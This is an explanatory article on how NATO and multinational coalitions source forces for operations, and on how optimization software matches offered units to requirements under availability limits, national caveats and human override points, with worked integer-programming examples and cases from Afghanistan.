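# Human override and control points in automated military force planning

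## How do nations decide which forces to send to a joint operation?

Automated force planning uses software to propose which military units should take part in an operation, when they should arrive and what each should do. The software uses data on where the units are, how soon they can move, what they can do and what their governments permit. Human planners then accept, change or reject the proposal. Planning is hardest when several nations run an operation together, because the units belong to different governments and no commander can simply take the ones they want.

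NATO is the obvious case to study because it has assembled forces from its members for decades and has published an outline of its procedure. NATO's *Troop contributions* explains that the alliance has 32 sovereign members and no military forces of its own, apart from some specialised equipment such as surveillance aircraft. It has to ask its members for nearly everything else.

### What to build and what to send

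Governments decide over years how many brigades, tanker aircraft or field hospitals to have. NATO steers these decisions through its Defence Planning Process, which turns the needs of its defence plans into capability targets for each member. In April 2025 the Dutch government told its parliament, the Staten-Generaal, that a country's share takes into account its economic and technical potential, its population, and a fair division of cost and risk. The process is slow. In June 2024 the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2024) reported that the total minimum need was known but not yet divided among allies, and that ministers would not endorse the result until October 2025.

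Force generation is the process by which an alliance obtains units from its members for an approved operation. One step in this process is sourcing, which matches specific existing units to the operation's stated requirements. If the operation needs an engineer company by day 15, for example, someone must find a particular company that can be there by then. If the allies have too few engineer companies, better matching cannot make up the shortfall.

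### From a list of needs to named units

NATO developed its present procedure during its operations in Bosnia and Herzegovina and later in Kosovo. It begins when the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, consents to an operation. Military staff then draft a concept of operations that sets out the minimum forces needed. In an older NATO account, the Council must approve this concept and release a Force Activation Directive before the command under the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the officer responsible for all NATO operations, starts to gather forces.

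The operational commander, who will run the mission, lists the staff, equipment and units it needs in the Combined Joint Statement of Requirements. "Combined" means that several nations take part, and "joint" means that several services do. Each line of the statement is a requirement. The Force Generation Branch at SACEUR's headquarters works with the National Military Representatives, the officers who represent their countries there, to pass the list to the member countries and sometimes to partners outside the alliance.

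Nations then work out what they can spare, which depends on the size and structure of their forces, what they have already promised elsewhere and how busy their units are. Many offer complete formed units. A single battle group may include infantry, armoured reconnaissance, an artillery battery and its own support troops, so one offer can meet several requirements on the list, and the nation may not want to split the group up.

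Governments make their formal offers at a force generation conference. In *Multinational Training and Force Integration*, a 2006 lecture, the Danish general Ole Kandborg, a former director of NATO's International Military Staff, observed that the conference often reveals duplicate offers, of infantry for example, while other needs remain uncovered. The gaps tend to be in what he called force multipliers, including strategic lift and the means to suppress enemy air defences. The Deputy SACEUR, who coordinates contributions, helps close these gaps, as do the framework nations. These countries lead an operation or a central piece of it, typically supply its command element and much of the force, and seek the rest from their allies.

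The process ends when each nation has replied with a Force Preparation message (FORCEPREP), which records the details of its contribution and any limits on its use.

The commander states the need and the alliance staff look for units to meet it, but each national government decides whether to send its unit. NATO says explicitly that governments make the final decision, even though its Force Generation Branch is responsible for filling the list of required units. A staff officer can say that he prefers a Danish engineer company to a Spanish one, but he cannot order either to come.

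### Limits that travel with the units

Units usually arrive with conditions on their use. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and how a unit may use force. A rule might allow a convoy's guards to return fire but forbid them to pursue the attackers into a village. A national caveat is a limit that a contributing nation sets on how its units may be used. A government might lend a helicopter squadron on condition that it never flies outside the northern province.

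Caveats and rules of engagement overlap. NATO lists geography, logistics, time, rules of engagement and command status as typical subjects of caveats, so a nation that holds its soldiers to stricter rules of engagement than the rest of the force has in effect imposed a caveat. Whether a caveat affects sourcing depends on the requirement. A helicopter squadron restricted to the north can fill a requirement there but not in the south, however ready it is. NATO asks nations for as few caveats as possible because they limit how a commander can respond when the situation changes, which was a common complaint in Afghanistan.

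### The NATO Force Model

During the Cold War, NATO arranged forces in advance so that it mostly did not have to spend time requesting them after a crisis began. *Taking Charge* (Ruiz Palmer and Simón, 2026) describes how governments designated large, predominantly national formations in peacetime as either "assigned" or "earmarked" and tied them to detailed war plans. The designation determined how ready a formation had to be and the conditions under which it would pass to NATO command. This arrangement loosened once the alliance turned to expeditions abroad. According to *Making Sense of Multinational Cooperation* (Kraft, 2024), from the 1990s most multinational corps no longer had permanent control of fighting units and received them temporarily for specific tasks.

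The NATO Force Model, which the allies agreed at their Madrid summit in 2022, goes some way back towards the older system. Members designate some forces for SACEUR's use in peacetime and identify a larger pool for crisis or war. NATO sorts these forces by how soon they can be ready:

| Tier | Readiness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0–10 days |
| 2 | 10–30 days |
| 3 | 30–180 days |

In 2022 Encompass, a magazine on European affairs, gave the aim of the NATO Force Model as 300,000 troops at high readiness, all pre-assigned to specific defence plans, compared with about 40,000 at high readiness at the time. *Rebalancing NATO's Command* (Ruiz Palmer and Simón, 2026) cites a reported requirement of 100 combined-arms brigades, 1,400 fighter aircraft and 250 surface warships and attack submarines. NATO says the model replaced the NATO Response Force, a smaller rotating force dating from 2002, in July 2024.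 The Dutch defence minister dates the model's implementation to 1 January 2025.

The listed units may not all be able to do what their entries state. Deni (2024), in *The New NATO Force Model*, recommended snap exercises and inspection visits to make sure that the forces are manned, trained and equipped. NATO has a process for declaring and verifying readiness, but an entry of "ten days" could still be wrong, and any software that selects units from such entries inherits their errors.

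The pool changed in 2026, when the United States decided to guarantee fewer forces to the NATO Force Model. A senior NATO official confirmed this at a briefing reported by UK Defence Journal, and described the model as the set of forces SACEUR knows he can count on. Washington had told its allies on 22 May, according to Großwald's *Grynkewich Details US NATO Force Model Cuts*, and a force-sourcing conference followed at SACEUR's headquarters on 2 and 3 June. The public announcement came on 3 June. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Reduces Forces Committed to NATO* lists combat aircraft, refuelling aircraft and naval vessels among the apparent reductions.

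The exact figures come from press reports about classified documents, and they do not fully agree. Großwald, citing Der Spiegel, reports a one-third cut in the American fighters offered to the crisis pool, along with fewer destroyers and no submarines. Militarnyi's *USA Cuts Number of Fighters, Drones, and Ships*, citing Welt, also reports a one-third cut in fighters, as well as the loss of half of the aircraft carriers, cruisers and destroyers and all the long-range reconnaissance drones.

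SACEUR's staff thus had a sourcing problem in peacetime. Newsday (2026) described the Force Model as "Plan A", the list of what commanders can call on in phases over the first six months of a conflict, and reported that SACEUR was weighing alternatives to it. *US tells Europe, Canada to boost NATO air and naval forces* (Siebold, 2026) quotes a spokesman for his headquarters as telling Reuters, "Nations just need to assign the capabilities they have to NATO." Some replacements came quickly. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's report to parliament, *Verslag NAVO DMM en UDCG 18 juni 2026* (2026), records an offer of MQ-9 Reaper drones in place of American capabilities. It also records an American review over the following six months and a warning that lagging European contributions could lead to further cuts, so planners had no reason to treat the June numbers as final.

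### What the commander may order without asking again

Most forces stay under national command until their governments transfer them to NATO, as *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, points out. Assigning a unit to a plan does not change this. NATO notes that the rules for deployment and for transfer of authority can vary from country to country.

For Sweden's 2026 contribution to NATO, the Swedish parliament (the Riksdag) set limits, the government acted within them, and the alliance commander gained authority over the battlegroup only after a formal transfer. For NATO's deterrence and defence, the government may deploy up to 1,700 people in ground and special forces units, 700 in marine units and 600 in air and air defence units, according to the Riksdag's *Swedish contribution to NATO’s deterrence and defence in 2026*. A further decision allowed up to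 1,200 people for NATO's presence in Finland, according to the Riksdag's *Swedish contribution to NATO’s presence in Finland*. Defence Blog's *Sweden puts soldiers under NATO command on Russia’s doorstep* reports that Sweden formally transferred authority over its battlegroup to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) at a ceremony in Boden on 6 June 2026. Since December 2025, the government has also had its own mandate to send limited numbers for a limited time in urgent cases, according to the Riksdag's *New decision-making procedure for participation in NATO’s overall deterrence and defence activities*.

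Once a nation transfers its forces, the commander has considerable freedom in how to use them. When the Netherlands and other allies handed over their troops in the eastern battlegroups in 2022, the Dutch government told parliament that SACEUR could move and employ those units within limits set by the Council. A ministers' letter of May 2025 describes the same mandate over the battlegroup in Lithuania, so the arrangement was not just a short-term emergency measure.

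SACEUR's widest published authority is over the Allied Reaction Force, a component of the Force Model that draws on voluntary contributions, with reinforcement from the wider pool when required. According to NATO's *Allied Reaction Force (ARF)*, it can deploy "immediately on the orders" of SACEUR. This authority developed over several years. According to an account published by the Atlantic Council, an earlier SACEUR, General Philip Breedlove, had gained the power to alert, mobilise and stage troops while governments were still debating whether to deploy them. *Understanding NATO’s Concept for Deterrence and Defense of the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Monaghan, Elgin and Moller, 2024) reports that a directive under the alliance's 2020 defence concept went further, letting SACEUR deploy elements of the old Response Force in peacetime without the Council's approval, and compares the change to the Cold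 War alert system.

National consent therefore now comes earlier, and for some units it covers a range of future orders, but it is still required. Anyone selecting forces has to distinguish units whose governments have already agreed from those whose governments probably will. Including the second group requires a political forecast, which readiness reports don't contain.

### Why planners want software, and where people can overrule it

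The number of ways to source an operation grows quickly with the number of requirements. If an operation has only 20 requirements and nations have offered five suitable units for each, all different, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, complete selections. Caveats, arrival dates and transport shortages rule out many of these, but someone has to work out which. The choices also interact, because a unit chosen for one requirement may use up the ships needed for another.

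Short deadlines make the problem worse. For the old Response Force, Kandborg described a conference held a year and a half before each readiness period, which left a year for national preparation and six months for training together. Tier 1 of the Force Model allows ten days at most. When a large ally withdraws a third of its fighters from the pool, the staff have to revisit every plan that counted on them. Planners therefore have good reason to want a program to do the first pass, and NATO has already bought an AI-enabled system, the Maven Smart System, for its operations command.

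A control point is a place in the planning process where a person can see, change, approve or reject what the tool does. An override is a human decision that replaces or forbids the tool's choice. Suppose the tool proposes an engineer company for day 15, but a planner has heard that the company's bridging equipment is in the workshop until day 30. She forbids the choice, and the tool has to find another company or report that none is suitable.

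Long before there was any software, people could intervene in force generation when the Council approved the concept, when the commander wrote the list, and when governments answered it. A selection tool adds points of intervention within the staff's own step, between the offers and the proposed match, where experienced officers used to weigh the options in their heads. The authority to intervene there is limited. A planner at headquarters can overrule the program's choice of a unit, and a colleague can reverse her decision the same afternoon, but nobody at headquarters can reverse a government's refusal to send its own unit.

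## How does a program choose units from several nations?

After a force generation conference, the staff have to match the units that nations have offered to a list of requirements. Operations researchers call this an assignment problem. A computer can solve it once the staff have put into numbers what they are choosing, what makes one choice better than another, and which choices are not allowed.

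The choice itself becomes a set of yes/no variables. For each unit u and requirement r, x(u,r) is 1 if unit u fills requirement r and 0 if it does not. Each pair also has a suitability score, s(u,r), which expresses how well that unit would meet that need. The program looks for the ones and zeros that solve this problem:

- maximise Σ s(u,r) · x(u,r) over all units and requirements
- for each requirement r, Σ x(u,r) ≤ 1 over all units (at most one unit per requirement)
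- for each unit u, Σ x(u,r) ≤ 1 over all requirements (at most one requirement per unit)
- for each nation n, Σ x(u,r) ≤ c(n) over that nation's units and all requirements, where c(n) is the most units it will send
- x(u,r) = 0 if unit u is of the wrong type for r, would arrive too late, or has a caveat that rules out the task

These limits are all hard constraints, which means that the program may never break them.

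Because the second line allows "at most one" unit per requirement, the program can return a partial plan when a requirement has no suitable unit. If the staff wrote "exactly one" instead, a single such requirement would leave the program with no answer. But with "at most one", the program may leave a requirement empty even though a unit could fill it, if that raises the total elsewhere.

### A small example

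In an invented example, an operation has three requirements. P is an infantry battalion that must arrive by day 10 and patrol at night. H is a medical helicopter unit, also needed by day 10, and E is an engineer company needed by day 15. Three nations have offered six units in total, and nation A will send only one of the two it offered.

| Unit | Could fill | Ready on day | Score | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
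| A-infantry | P | 7 | 6 | none |
| B-infantry | P | 5 | 9 | no night patrols |
| B-helicopter | H | 8 | 8 | none |
| C-helicopter | H | 12 | 9 | none |
| A-engineers | E | 14 | 7 | none |
| C-engineers | E | 10 | 5 | none |

B-infantry, C-helicopter and A-engineers have the highest total score, 25, but B-infantry may not patrol at night and C-helicopter would arrive two days late. That leaves A-infantry as the only candidate for P and B-helicopter as the only one for H. Sending A-infantry uses up nation A's single place, so the engineers have to come from nation C. The total is 6 + 8 + 5 = 19. The best alternative leaves P empty and takes A-engineers, for a total of 15.

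If nation B dropped its caveat, B-infantry would fill P, nation A could use its one place for engineers, and the total would rise by five points to 24, with three points from the infantry and two from the engineers. So nation C's engineers must be sent because nation B won't let its infantry patrol at night. A planner who looked only at the engineer line would see a company scoring 5 chosen over one scoring 7, with no explanation on that line.

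### How the solver searches

This example can be worked by hand, but a real operation has too many possible selections for a solver to list them all. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) describes linear relaxation combined with branch-and-bound as the usual method for problems made up of yes/no choices.

Relaxation allows units to be divided, so x(u,r) may be a fraction such as 0.4 as well as 0 or 1. The relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and its best score is an upper limit on the score with whole units, because allowing fractions cannot lower the best score. If the relaxed answer contains only whole units, as in the example, the solver has finished. This happens whenever the limits are only those listed above, because the problem is then equivalent to a flow from nations through units to requirements, which always has a best solution in whole numbers.

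Real operations have other limits, such as transport. Suppose the chosen units must share a ship with room for 100 vehicles. A-infantry brings 50, either engineer company brings 40 and B-helicopter brings 20, so the 19-point plan needs 110 spaces and no longer fits. The solver must now branch. It picks a unit that the relaxed answer includes only in part, then solves the problem once with that unit left out and once with it included.

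| Step | Decisions fixed so far | Best relaxed score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 18.2 | cuts up A-infantry and both engineer companies |
| 2 | A-infantry stays | 15 | whole units: B-helicopter and A-engineers |
| 3 | A-infantry goes | 17.75 | takes three-quarters of C-engineers |
| 4 | A-infantry goes, C-engineers stay | 14 | worse than 15, so drop it |
| 5 | A-infantry and C-engineers go | 15 | takes half of B-helicopter and cannot beat 15, so drop it |

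The answer is the 15-point plan from step 2. The solver saves work by skipping any branch whose ceiling is no higher than the score of a plan it has already found. In a large problem, a skipped branch may contain billions of selections. A planner short of time could also stop after step 3, with a 15-point plan and a guarantee that no plan could score more than 17.75.

The method is not guaranteed to be fast. *The Service Academy Brigade Reassignment Problem* (2022), which is about placing midshipmen in companies, notes that the generalized assignment problem, where each agent has a budget and can take several tasks, is NP-hard. This means no known method solves every large case quickly, although solvers can often handle the cases that come up in practice.

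The plan with the ship also leaves the night patrol unfilled. If the staff consider the patrol essential, they have to add that requirement to the problem, for example by requiring exactly one unit for P. The program would then choose A-infantry and B-helicopter, for 14 points, and no engineers.

### What the scores decide

Integer programming, in which some or all variables must be whole numbers, is common in military planning. *Operational Research* (2023), a review of the field, mentions its use for assigning weapons to targets and scheduling training. It has also been used to choose forces. Punches (2002), in *A Large Scale Integer Linear Program as a Decision Support Tool*, valued a mix of forces by adding up how well each weapon system suited its task, within limits on stocks and the lift available to move them.

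Adding up scores is itself a policy, and it can produce results that the people who set the scores did not intend. *Optimizing Global Force Management for Special Operations Forces* (LaCaille, 2016) presents a model that assigns American special operations units to missions over the 52 weeks of a year. The command already had a ranked list of missions, and one staff member spent about 80 hours matching units to it by hand in a spreadsheet. The model uses yes/no variables for units and missions, and it counts a mission as filled only if every part of it is filled. It also makes a unit unavailable while it recovers, so a unit deployed for 180 days might be unavailable for 360.

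On a small invented dataset, the model left a high-ranked mission unfilled because several lower-ranked missions needed the same units and were together worth more. LaCaille attributed this partly to the mission values, which ran from 20 for the first mission down to 1 for the twentieth. The tenth and eleventh missions were therefore worth 11 and 10, which together outweigh the first, though a commander who ranks a mission first probably doesn't intend that.

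The model was useful in practice because an analyst could see which type of unit ran out in which week, add units or change recovery times, and solve again. LaCaille estimated that an analyst could answer the stakeholders' what-if questions in about a week. This was not possible in any reasonable time with the manual process.

A model of surveillance aircraft shows how sensitive such results can be to a stated preference. *Optimization case study* (Carrillo, 2016), written at the Naval Postgraduate School like LaCaille's thesis, divided hours of live aerial video among six American regional commands. The commands had 20 requirements totaling 1,902 hours a day, but the five types of aircraft could supply only 902. The figures were hypothetical because the real ones are classified.

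Carrillo's variables were the hours of video, which could take any value, and the number of launch-and-recovery crews for each of two types of drone, which had to be a whole number. Each hour's value was the requirement's priority, on a scale from 10 to 100, multiplied by a factor for how well the aircraft suited the requirement. Since supply could not meet demand, Carrillo made full coverage a soft constraint, which the program could violate with a penalty to the plan's score. When every aircraft suited every requirement equally, the program fully met 12 requirements, assigned 39 of the 450 hours required for a thirteenth, and assigned no hours to the other seven.

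Carrillo then changed the factors for the largest requirement, which had been receiving all of its 727 hours a day. He raised the factor for crewed aircraft to 1.5 and cut the factor for drones to 0.5, to represent a case where a partner nation refuses to let drones fly from its territory and the command needs crewed aircraft. The requirement then received only 212 hours, which was all the crewed aircraft could fly, because the drones were worth more elsewhere. The other 515 hours went to two lower-priority requirements of the same command. Setting the drone factor to zero, which amounts to a ban, also gave the requirement 212 hours. With aircraft this scarce, a preference had the same effect as a ban, so a command that entered one casually could lose most of its coverage for that requirement.

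Carrillo also noted that the Secretary of Defense weighed politics and the readiness of the forces, as well as the official priorities, in the real allocations for 2015 and 2016. A gap between the program's answer and the actual decision can therefore be informative, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

Newer work has the same structure. *A Workforce Optimization Model for U.S. Army Force Structure Optimization* (Gargin, Boardman and LaCasse, 2024) matches American army units to missions over successive periods by unit type, active or reserve status and the regional command they serve. Staff software has to gather the data first. According to DefenseScoop's *Joint Staff pursues major step forward to enhance ORION force management platform* (2025), the US Joint Staff's ORION platform combines data from each service and lets planners experiment with courses of action, which are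 complete options for carrying out a mission. At the time, the Joint Staff was planning to add AI to it. An older American project had a similar purpose. *Preferred Force Generation (PFG)* reports that planners could not quickly name a set of likely units for a plan, and that formal sourcing drills were too infrequent to support every plan that needed one.

### Bang's coalition model

These American models mostly deal with units that answer to one government. *Coalition Modeling in Humanitarian Assistance Operations* (Bang, 2006) presents a model for planning a relief operation by a temporary multinational coalition. Sungwan Bang was a South Korean army captain studying at the US Air Force Institute of Technology.

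A coalition usually has several aims that conflict, so Bang used goal programming. The planner turns each aim into a target and ranks the targets, and the program minimises how far the plan falls short of them. Bang's ranking is strict, so the program considers the second target only among plans that come as close as possible to the first. This avoids LaCaille's difficulty, because no number of minor successes can outweigh a major one. But it also means that a tiny gain on the first target justifies any loss on the second.

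The planning model consists of three sub-models:

- The allocation model sends search-and-rescue, construction and medical units to tasks over time. It treats each unit's schedule as a path through a network of places and periods, so that travel time counts. Its first goal is to minimise deaths and its second is to minimise untreated patients.
- The support model moves supplies. It assigns trucks and helicopters to supply points and routes many kinds of goods through one network, first to reduce shortages and then to reduce cost.
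- The grouping model attaches security, communications and maintenance units to those that cannot operate alone. After meeting their needs as far as possible, it minimises a "pair-wise interaction cost", a number for bad relations between two nations. Because the cost depends on which two units end up together, the program has to multiply pairs of yes/no variables, which makes this a quadratic assignment problem.

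The program represents national limits as constraints. The allocation model can normally send a fraction of a unit to each of several places, but if a nation refuses to split its unit, the variable for assigning that unit to a place becomes yes/no. Other constraints keep a nation's units inside one host country, or set a minimum or maximum number of units for a region.

Bang tested the model on an invented earthquake affecting three host nations. The plan covered the first week. Twenty participants offered 20 units each for rescue, construction and medical work, plus 12 transport units. Three participants would help only one particular host nation, and five would not split their units.

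The first solution left one region of host nation 3 cut off for the whole week, because no unit went to reopen its road. Bang added a constraint that the road must be open from day 4 and solved the problem again.

| Estimate for the first week | First solution | Road open from day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, host nation 1 | 1,690 | 1,946 |
| Deaths, host nation 2 | 1,752 | 1,891 |
| Deaths, host nation 3 | 3,969 | 3,646 |
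| Deaths, total | 7,411 | 7,483 |
| Untreated patients | 7,662 | 6,402 |

The program ranks the first solution higher because it has 72 fewer deaths, but Bang preferred the second. He argued that leaving a region isolated would cause political trouble and hinder relief, and that a difference of under 1% might mean nothing when the data came from a hasty assessment. Both points are reasonable, though the second plan also moves a good deal of harm from host nation 3 to the other two, whose governments might disagree with him.

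The solution also divided some units awkwardly, sending 90% of one construction unit to one site and 10% to another. Bang reassigned four such units by hand, which made them easier to control but increased the estimated number of deaths by two.

In the supply results, the effect of a nation refusing to split its units depended on the type of unit. When every transport unit except two helicopter units had to stay whole, the total shortage was 7,169 containers, the same as under looser rules, because there were plenty of trucks. When the two helicopter units also had to stay whole, the shortage rose by about a third, to 9,602, because the helicopters could no longer serve all the places that trucks could not reach. Bang then chose a plan with a shortage of 8,480 because it guaranteed every delivery point at least 70% of critical supplies such as food and water.

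In the grouping model, the program found enough security and communications units but left three areas short of maintenance. It also held one communications unit in reserve, but that unit's nation would let it serve in only one host country. When Bang required a more flexible reserve, one area ran short of communications. He suggested splitting a unit, if its nation would agree.

### Negotiation as part of the method

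Bang included two steps for people to review and finish the program's plan. The first comes after the allocation and support models have run, and the second comes after the grouping model. At each step, the coalition headquarters decides whether the result is politically acceptable. If the plan divides a national unit, for instance, the headquarters raises this with the nation concerned. If the nation refuses, the analyst either changes the plan by hand or adds a constraint that keeps the unit whole and reruns the model.

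Bang argues that it may be impossible to collect all the constraints at the start, because some may not appear until there is a proposal to object to. For example, a government may never have considered whether its field hospital can serve in two places until a plan requires it. On this account, a refusal gives the program new information, and one or two rounds of refusal are a normal part of finding a plan.

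The evidence for the procedure is thin. Bang invented the scenario, randomly generated the scores for relations between nations, and judged for himself which plans a coalition would accept. No staff or government took part. He also assumed that the coalition commander has the authority to assign every unit to its tasks, which better fits the stage after nations have transferred their forces than the conference where they offer them.

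Recent mathematical work tries to anticipate some refusals. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026), which is not about military forces, formulates a program that sorts players into groups and solves a planning problem for each group. It then adds inequalities that exclude any arrangement that some smaller group would rather leave. In principle, a planner could use this to avoid proposing a coalition that two of its members would leave to work on their own. She would need to know what every possible group of nations could achieve by itself and how much each government valued the result. Governments are unlikely to tell her how much they value it.

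## How are availability and rules of engagement turned into constraints?

In the example with six units, the program ruled out a helicopter unit because it would arrive late and another unit because its government forbade night patrols. Someone first had to turn the helicopter unit's schedule and the government's restriction into data that the program could test.

### From a unit's record to a yes or no

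Suppose an operation needs a frigate from day 15 to day 75, counting from the day of the order. The staff have this record of one candidate:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Readiness | can sail 10 days after an order |
| Current deployment | on exercise until day 12, then 3 days in port |
| Voyage to the area | 4 days |
| End of the government's offer | day 60 |

The frigate cannot leave until it is both ready and free, so the program takes the later of those two dates and adds the voyage:

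earliest arrival = max(10, 12 + 3) + 4 = day 19

That is four days late, so the program sets x(u,r) to 0 for this ship and this requirement. Without the exercise, the frigate would arrive in time, on day 14.

The offer also ends 15 days before the requirement does. If the staff have written the requirement as one job for one ship, this also rules out the frigate. They could instead divide the 60 days into shorter periods, with a separate yes/no variable for each ship in each period, so that one ship can relieve another. The rotation would then need its own constraints, such as a few days of overlap for the handover and a rest for the ship that goes home, like the recovery time in LaCaille's model.

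NATO has kept data of this kind for decades. Puhl (1975) circulated a contents list for a NATO force planning database, with entries for readiness and availability, location, unit type and relationship to the command structure. Allied Maritime Command, NATO's naval headquarters, now tracks ships with the Maritime Availability Database. It was fully operational by March 2026, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (2026). Headquarters staff, maritime units and member nations all have access.

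The database records where each unit is and will be, its assigned tasks, the exercises and operations it is due to join, and the form of support it will give. Nations supply the data in messages. According to the NATO Innovation Hub, the software reads these messages automatically and enforces a standard format, and staff officers can update the entries. Previously, NATO had no software that could receive such messages and plot them on a map and timeline automatically.

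NATO's descriptions of the database present it as a tool for display and reporting and do not mention caveats, so a selection program would have to get those from another source. Data entry is still a control point, because an officer who edited a ship's end date would change the choices open to any program that drew on the database.

### When the record is out of date

If the frigate's exercise is missing from the record, the program calculates an arrival on day 14 and may select the ship. The staff discover the error when they try to task it. By then, the program may have assigned the only other suitable frigate to a different requirement, so correcting one date can mean changing several lines of the plan.

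The opposite error is harder to notice. If the navy cancels the exercise but nobody updates the record, the program excludes a ship that could have come. A hard constraint removes the ship before scoring, so a planner who checks every selected unit will still miss it. She would need a list of the units that missed the availability requirement by a few days, showing when each record was last updated.

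Someone also has to be responsible for updates. In *Knowledge Based Approach to OOTW Coalition Formation*, Pěchouček, Mařík and Bárta compare having the planner check periodically with each provider and having each provider send an update whenever its situation changes. They chose updates from providers for CPlanT, their experimental system for planning relief operations. This saves time in a crisis because the planner already has the offers, but a missing update may mean either that nothing has changed or that somebody forgot to report.

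Updates also require messages. If one event affects all n members of a group and each informs every other member, they send n(n − 1) messages, or 992 for an alliance of 32. With a central database, they would need only 32.

### Writing a caveat as a policy

Availability dates are easy to compare, but caveats are written as sentences. The *International Workshop on Knowledge-Based Planning for Coalition Forces* (1999) listed how to represent partners' capabilities and "operational constraints" among its open technical questions. Katia Sycara and colleagues, who later tested software assistants with human planners, used a representation that answers part of that question. It treats each policy as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, with a role, an action, a condition that activates it and a condition that ends it.

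Nation B's caveat from the earlier example, "our infantry will not patrol at night", could become:

| Part | Entry | What the staff have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Type | prohibition | Can anyone grant an exception? |
| Role | nation B's infantry battalion | Does it include soldiers lent to another unit? |
| Action | patrol outside the base | Does manning a checkpoint count? |
| Activation | sunset | Must a patrol be back by then, or only not set out? |
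| Expiry | sunrise | Does the whole rule lapse on some date? |

The program then compares the policy with requirement P. The policy's role matches B-infantry, its action matches the task, and the patrol hours overlap with the policy's active hours, so x(B-infantry, P) becomes 0. If the staff divided P into day patrols and night patrols, the policy would block only the night patrols. B-infantry could patrol by day, but the operation would need a second battalion at night.

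Canada's orders in Afghanistan used all three types. Saideman and Auerswald's *Comparing Caveats* quotes guidance from December 2003 that required approval from the defence headquarters in Ottawa before Canadian troops joined any operation with "a higher degree of risk". This is a prohibition combined with a permission that takes effect when Ottawa approves. By 2006 the Canadian commander, Brigadier General David Fraser, had a permission ("full freedom to authorize and conduct operations" within the limits of a targeting directive) and an obligation (to inform his superiors in advance whenever possible). A planner could count on Canadian troops at once under the 2006 orders, but under the 2003 guidance she would have had to wait for Ottawa to approve or refuse.

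### What an empty field means

No list of policies covers every task, so the program needs a default for tasks the list omits. It can allow any task that no policy forbids, or forbid any task that no policy allows.

The earlier example gave A-infantry's caveat as "none". Suppose this means that nation A has sent nothing about night patrols, while the nations offering helicopters and engineers have expressly permitted those tasks. If the program allows any task that no policy forbids, it returns the same 19-point plan. If it forbids any task that no policy allows, no unit can fill P, and the program falls back on the 15-point plan with nation A's engineers. Changing the default therefore changes two of the plan's three lines, even though every government's position is the same.

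The permissive default may assign a battalion to night patrols that its government would have refused, and the restrictive default may leave the patrols unfilled when the government would have agreed if asked. A third value, "unknown", seems better than both while there is still time to ask. The program could show the 19-point plan and mark it as dependent on nation A's answer.

### Caveats in Afghanistan

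The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, has left the fullest public record of caveats. Saideman and Auerswald cite two NATO generals, speaking in 2006 and 2008, who put the number of known caveats at 50 to 80. *Fighting against allies* (2014), a doctoral thesis that drew partly on leaked diplomatic cables, found more than 200 from 2002 to 2012. Both figures could be right, because the thesis covers ten years and the generals were describing the caveats they knew of at the time. The thesis also found that caveats constrained about a quarter of the force throughout that period, regardless of the force's size.

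Saideman and Auerswald interviewed about 85 senior officials and officers and rated the 16 nations that had more than 500 troops in Afghanistan in December 2009. The ratings mostly reflect limits on where troops could go and whether they could take part in offensive operations.

| Caveats | Nations |
|---|---|
| Tight | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Romania, Spain, Turkey |
| Medium | Australia, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
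| Medium, then loose | Canada, France |
| Loose | Denmark, Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

These are the authors' own judgements, since many governments classify their rules of engagement. They argue that coalition governments impose more caveats because parties that doubt a mission can demand conditions for supporting it. Of the eight nations they class as having had coalition governments for at least part of the period, all but Denmark had significant caveats. A planner could use this pattern to guess which nations might have undeclared restrictions, but it would be only a guess, because Romania and Spain had tight caveats without a coalition government.

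Some of the Afghan caveats would be easy to encode. *NATO at War*, a 2009 conference paper by Auerswald and Saideman, reports that at least one country's troops could not join missions with troops from a historical rival. If u and v are units from the two countries, and requirements r and q belong to the same mission, the constraint is x(u,r) + x(v,q) ≤ 1. The paper also reports that at least one ally apparently refused to carry Afghans in its helicopters, even injured ones, which rules those helicopters out for evacuating wounded Afghan soldiers.

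Other caveats depended on where a partner went. German troops, including the small teams that accompanied and trained Afghan army battalions, mostly had to stay in the north. When one of these battalions moved south, its German team stayed behind. A program that checked the caveat only at the start would have approved the team, because the battalion was still in the north then.

Under an exception to the German restriction, the minister of defence could let troops leave the north temporarily if the success of ISAF required it. The staff could encode this as a permission that the minister's approval activates, but they would still have to guess whether he would approve. German officials told Saideman and Auerswald that NATO commanders had never asked for German troops to come to an ally's aid, and that the minister could have agreed. Allied interviewees disputed this.

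### Rules that resist encoding

Some rules depend on a judgement that can only be made at the time. One German restriction prohibited lethal force unless an attack was under way or imminent. A program can exclude German units from planned offensives, but it cannot determine months ahead whether a particular attack will be imminent. The same difficulty arose after the 2006 NATO summit in Riga, where countries with caveats agreed that commanders could use their forces anywhere in Afghanistan "in extremis". Auerswald and Saideman point out that nobody knew exactly what this covered, so commanders could not plan on having those forces.

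A planner cannot encode a caveat she doesn't know about. NATO commanders have kept spreadsheets of declared caveats since at least the Bosnian operation, but governments are often less open about unofficial ones. Several NATO officers said the violence in Mitrovica after Kosovo declared independence in 2008 may have revealed restrictions that some members of the force there had not stated. Officers also described "soft caveats", where a unit avoids some activity because it expects trouble at home. No government has ordered these restrictions, so they may not be in any document.

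Even declared caveats change, sometimes quietly. In 2009, as violence rose around Kunduz, the German defence minister lifted restrictions on some offensive operations. Members of the parliamentary defence committee apparently did not learn of this until July, and were surprised. Saideman and Auerswald think the troops probably lost the new freedom in practice after a controversial airstrike that September. If the committee did not know the current rule, a coalition database could easily have been wrong too.

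Each contingent in Afghanistan had an officer who held its "red card" and could tell the coalition that his country would not take part in an operation. Often he had to call his capital first. In 2004 the Canadian government sometimes took 24 hours or more to answer, and on a few occasions the Canadian general commanding NATO's effort in Kabul had to find other troops while he waited. Several Canadian officers said that after a large prison break in 2008, a French training team and its Afghan battalion arrived about a day late because the team needed permission from Paris, and that this significantly affected an important operation.

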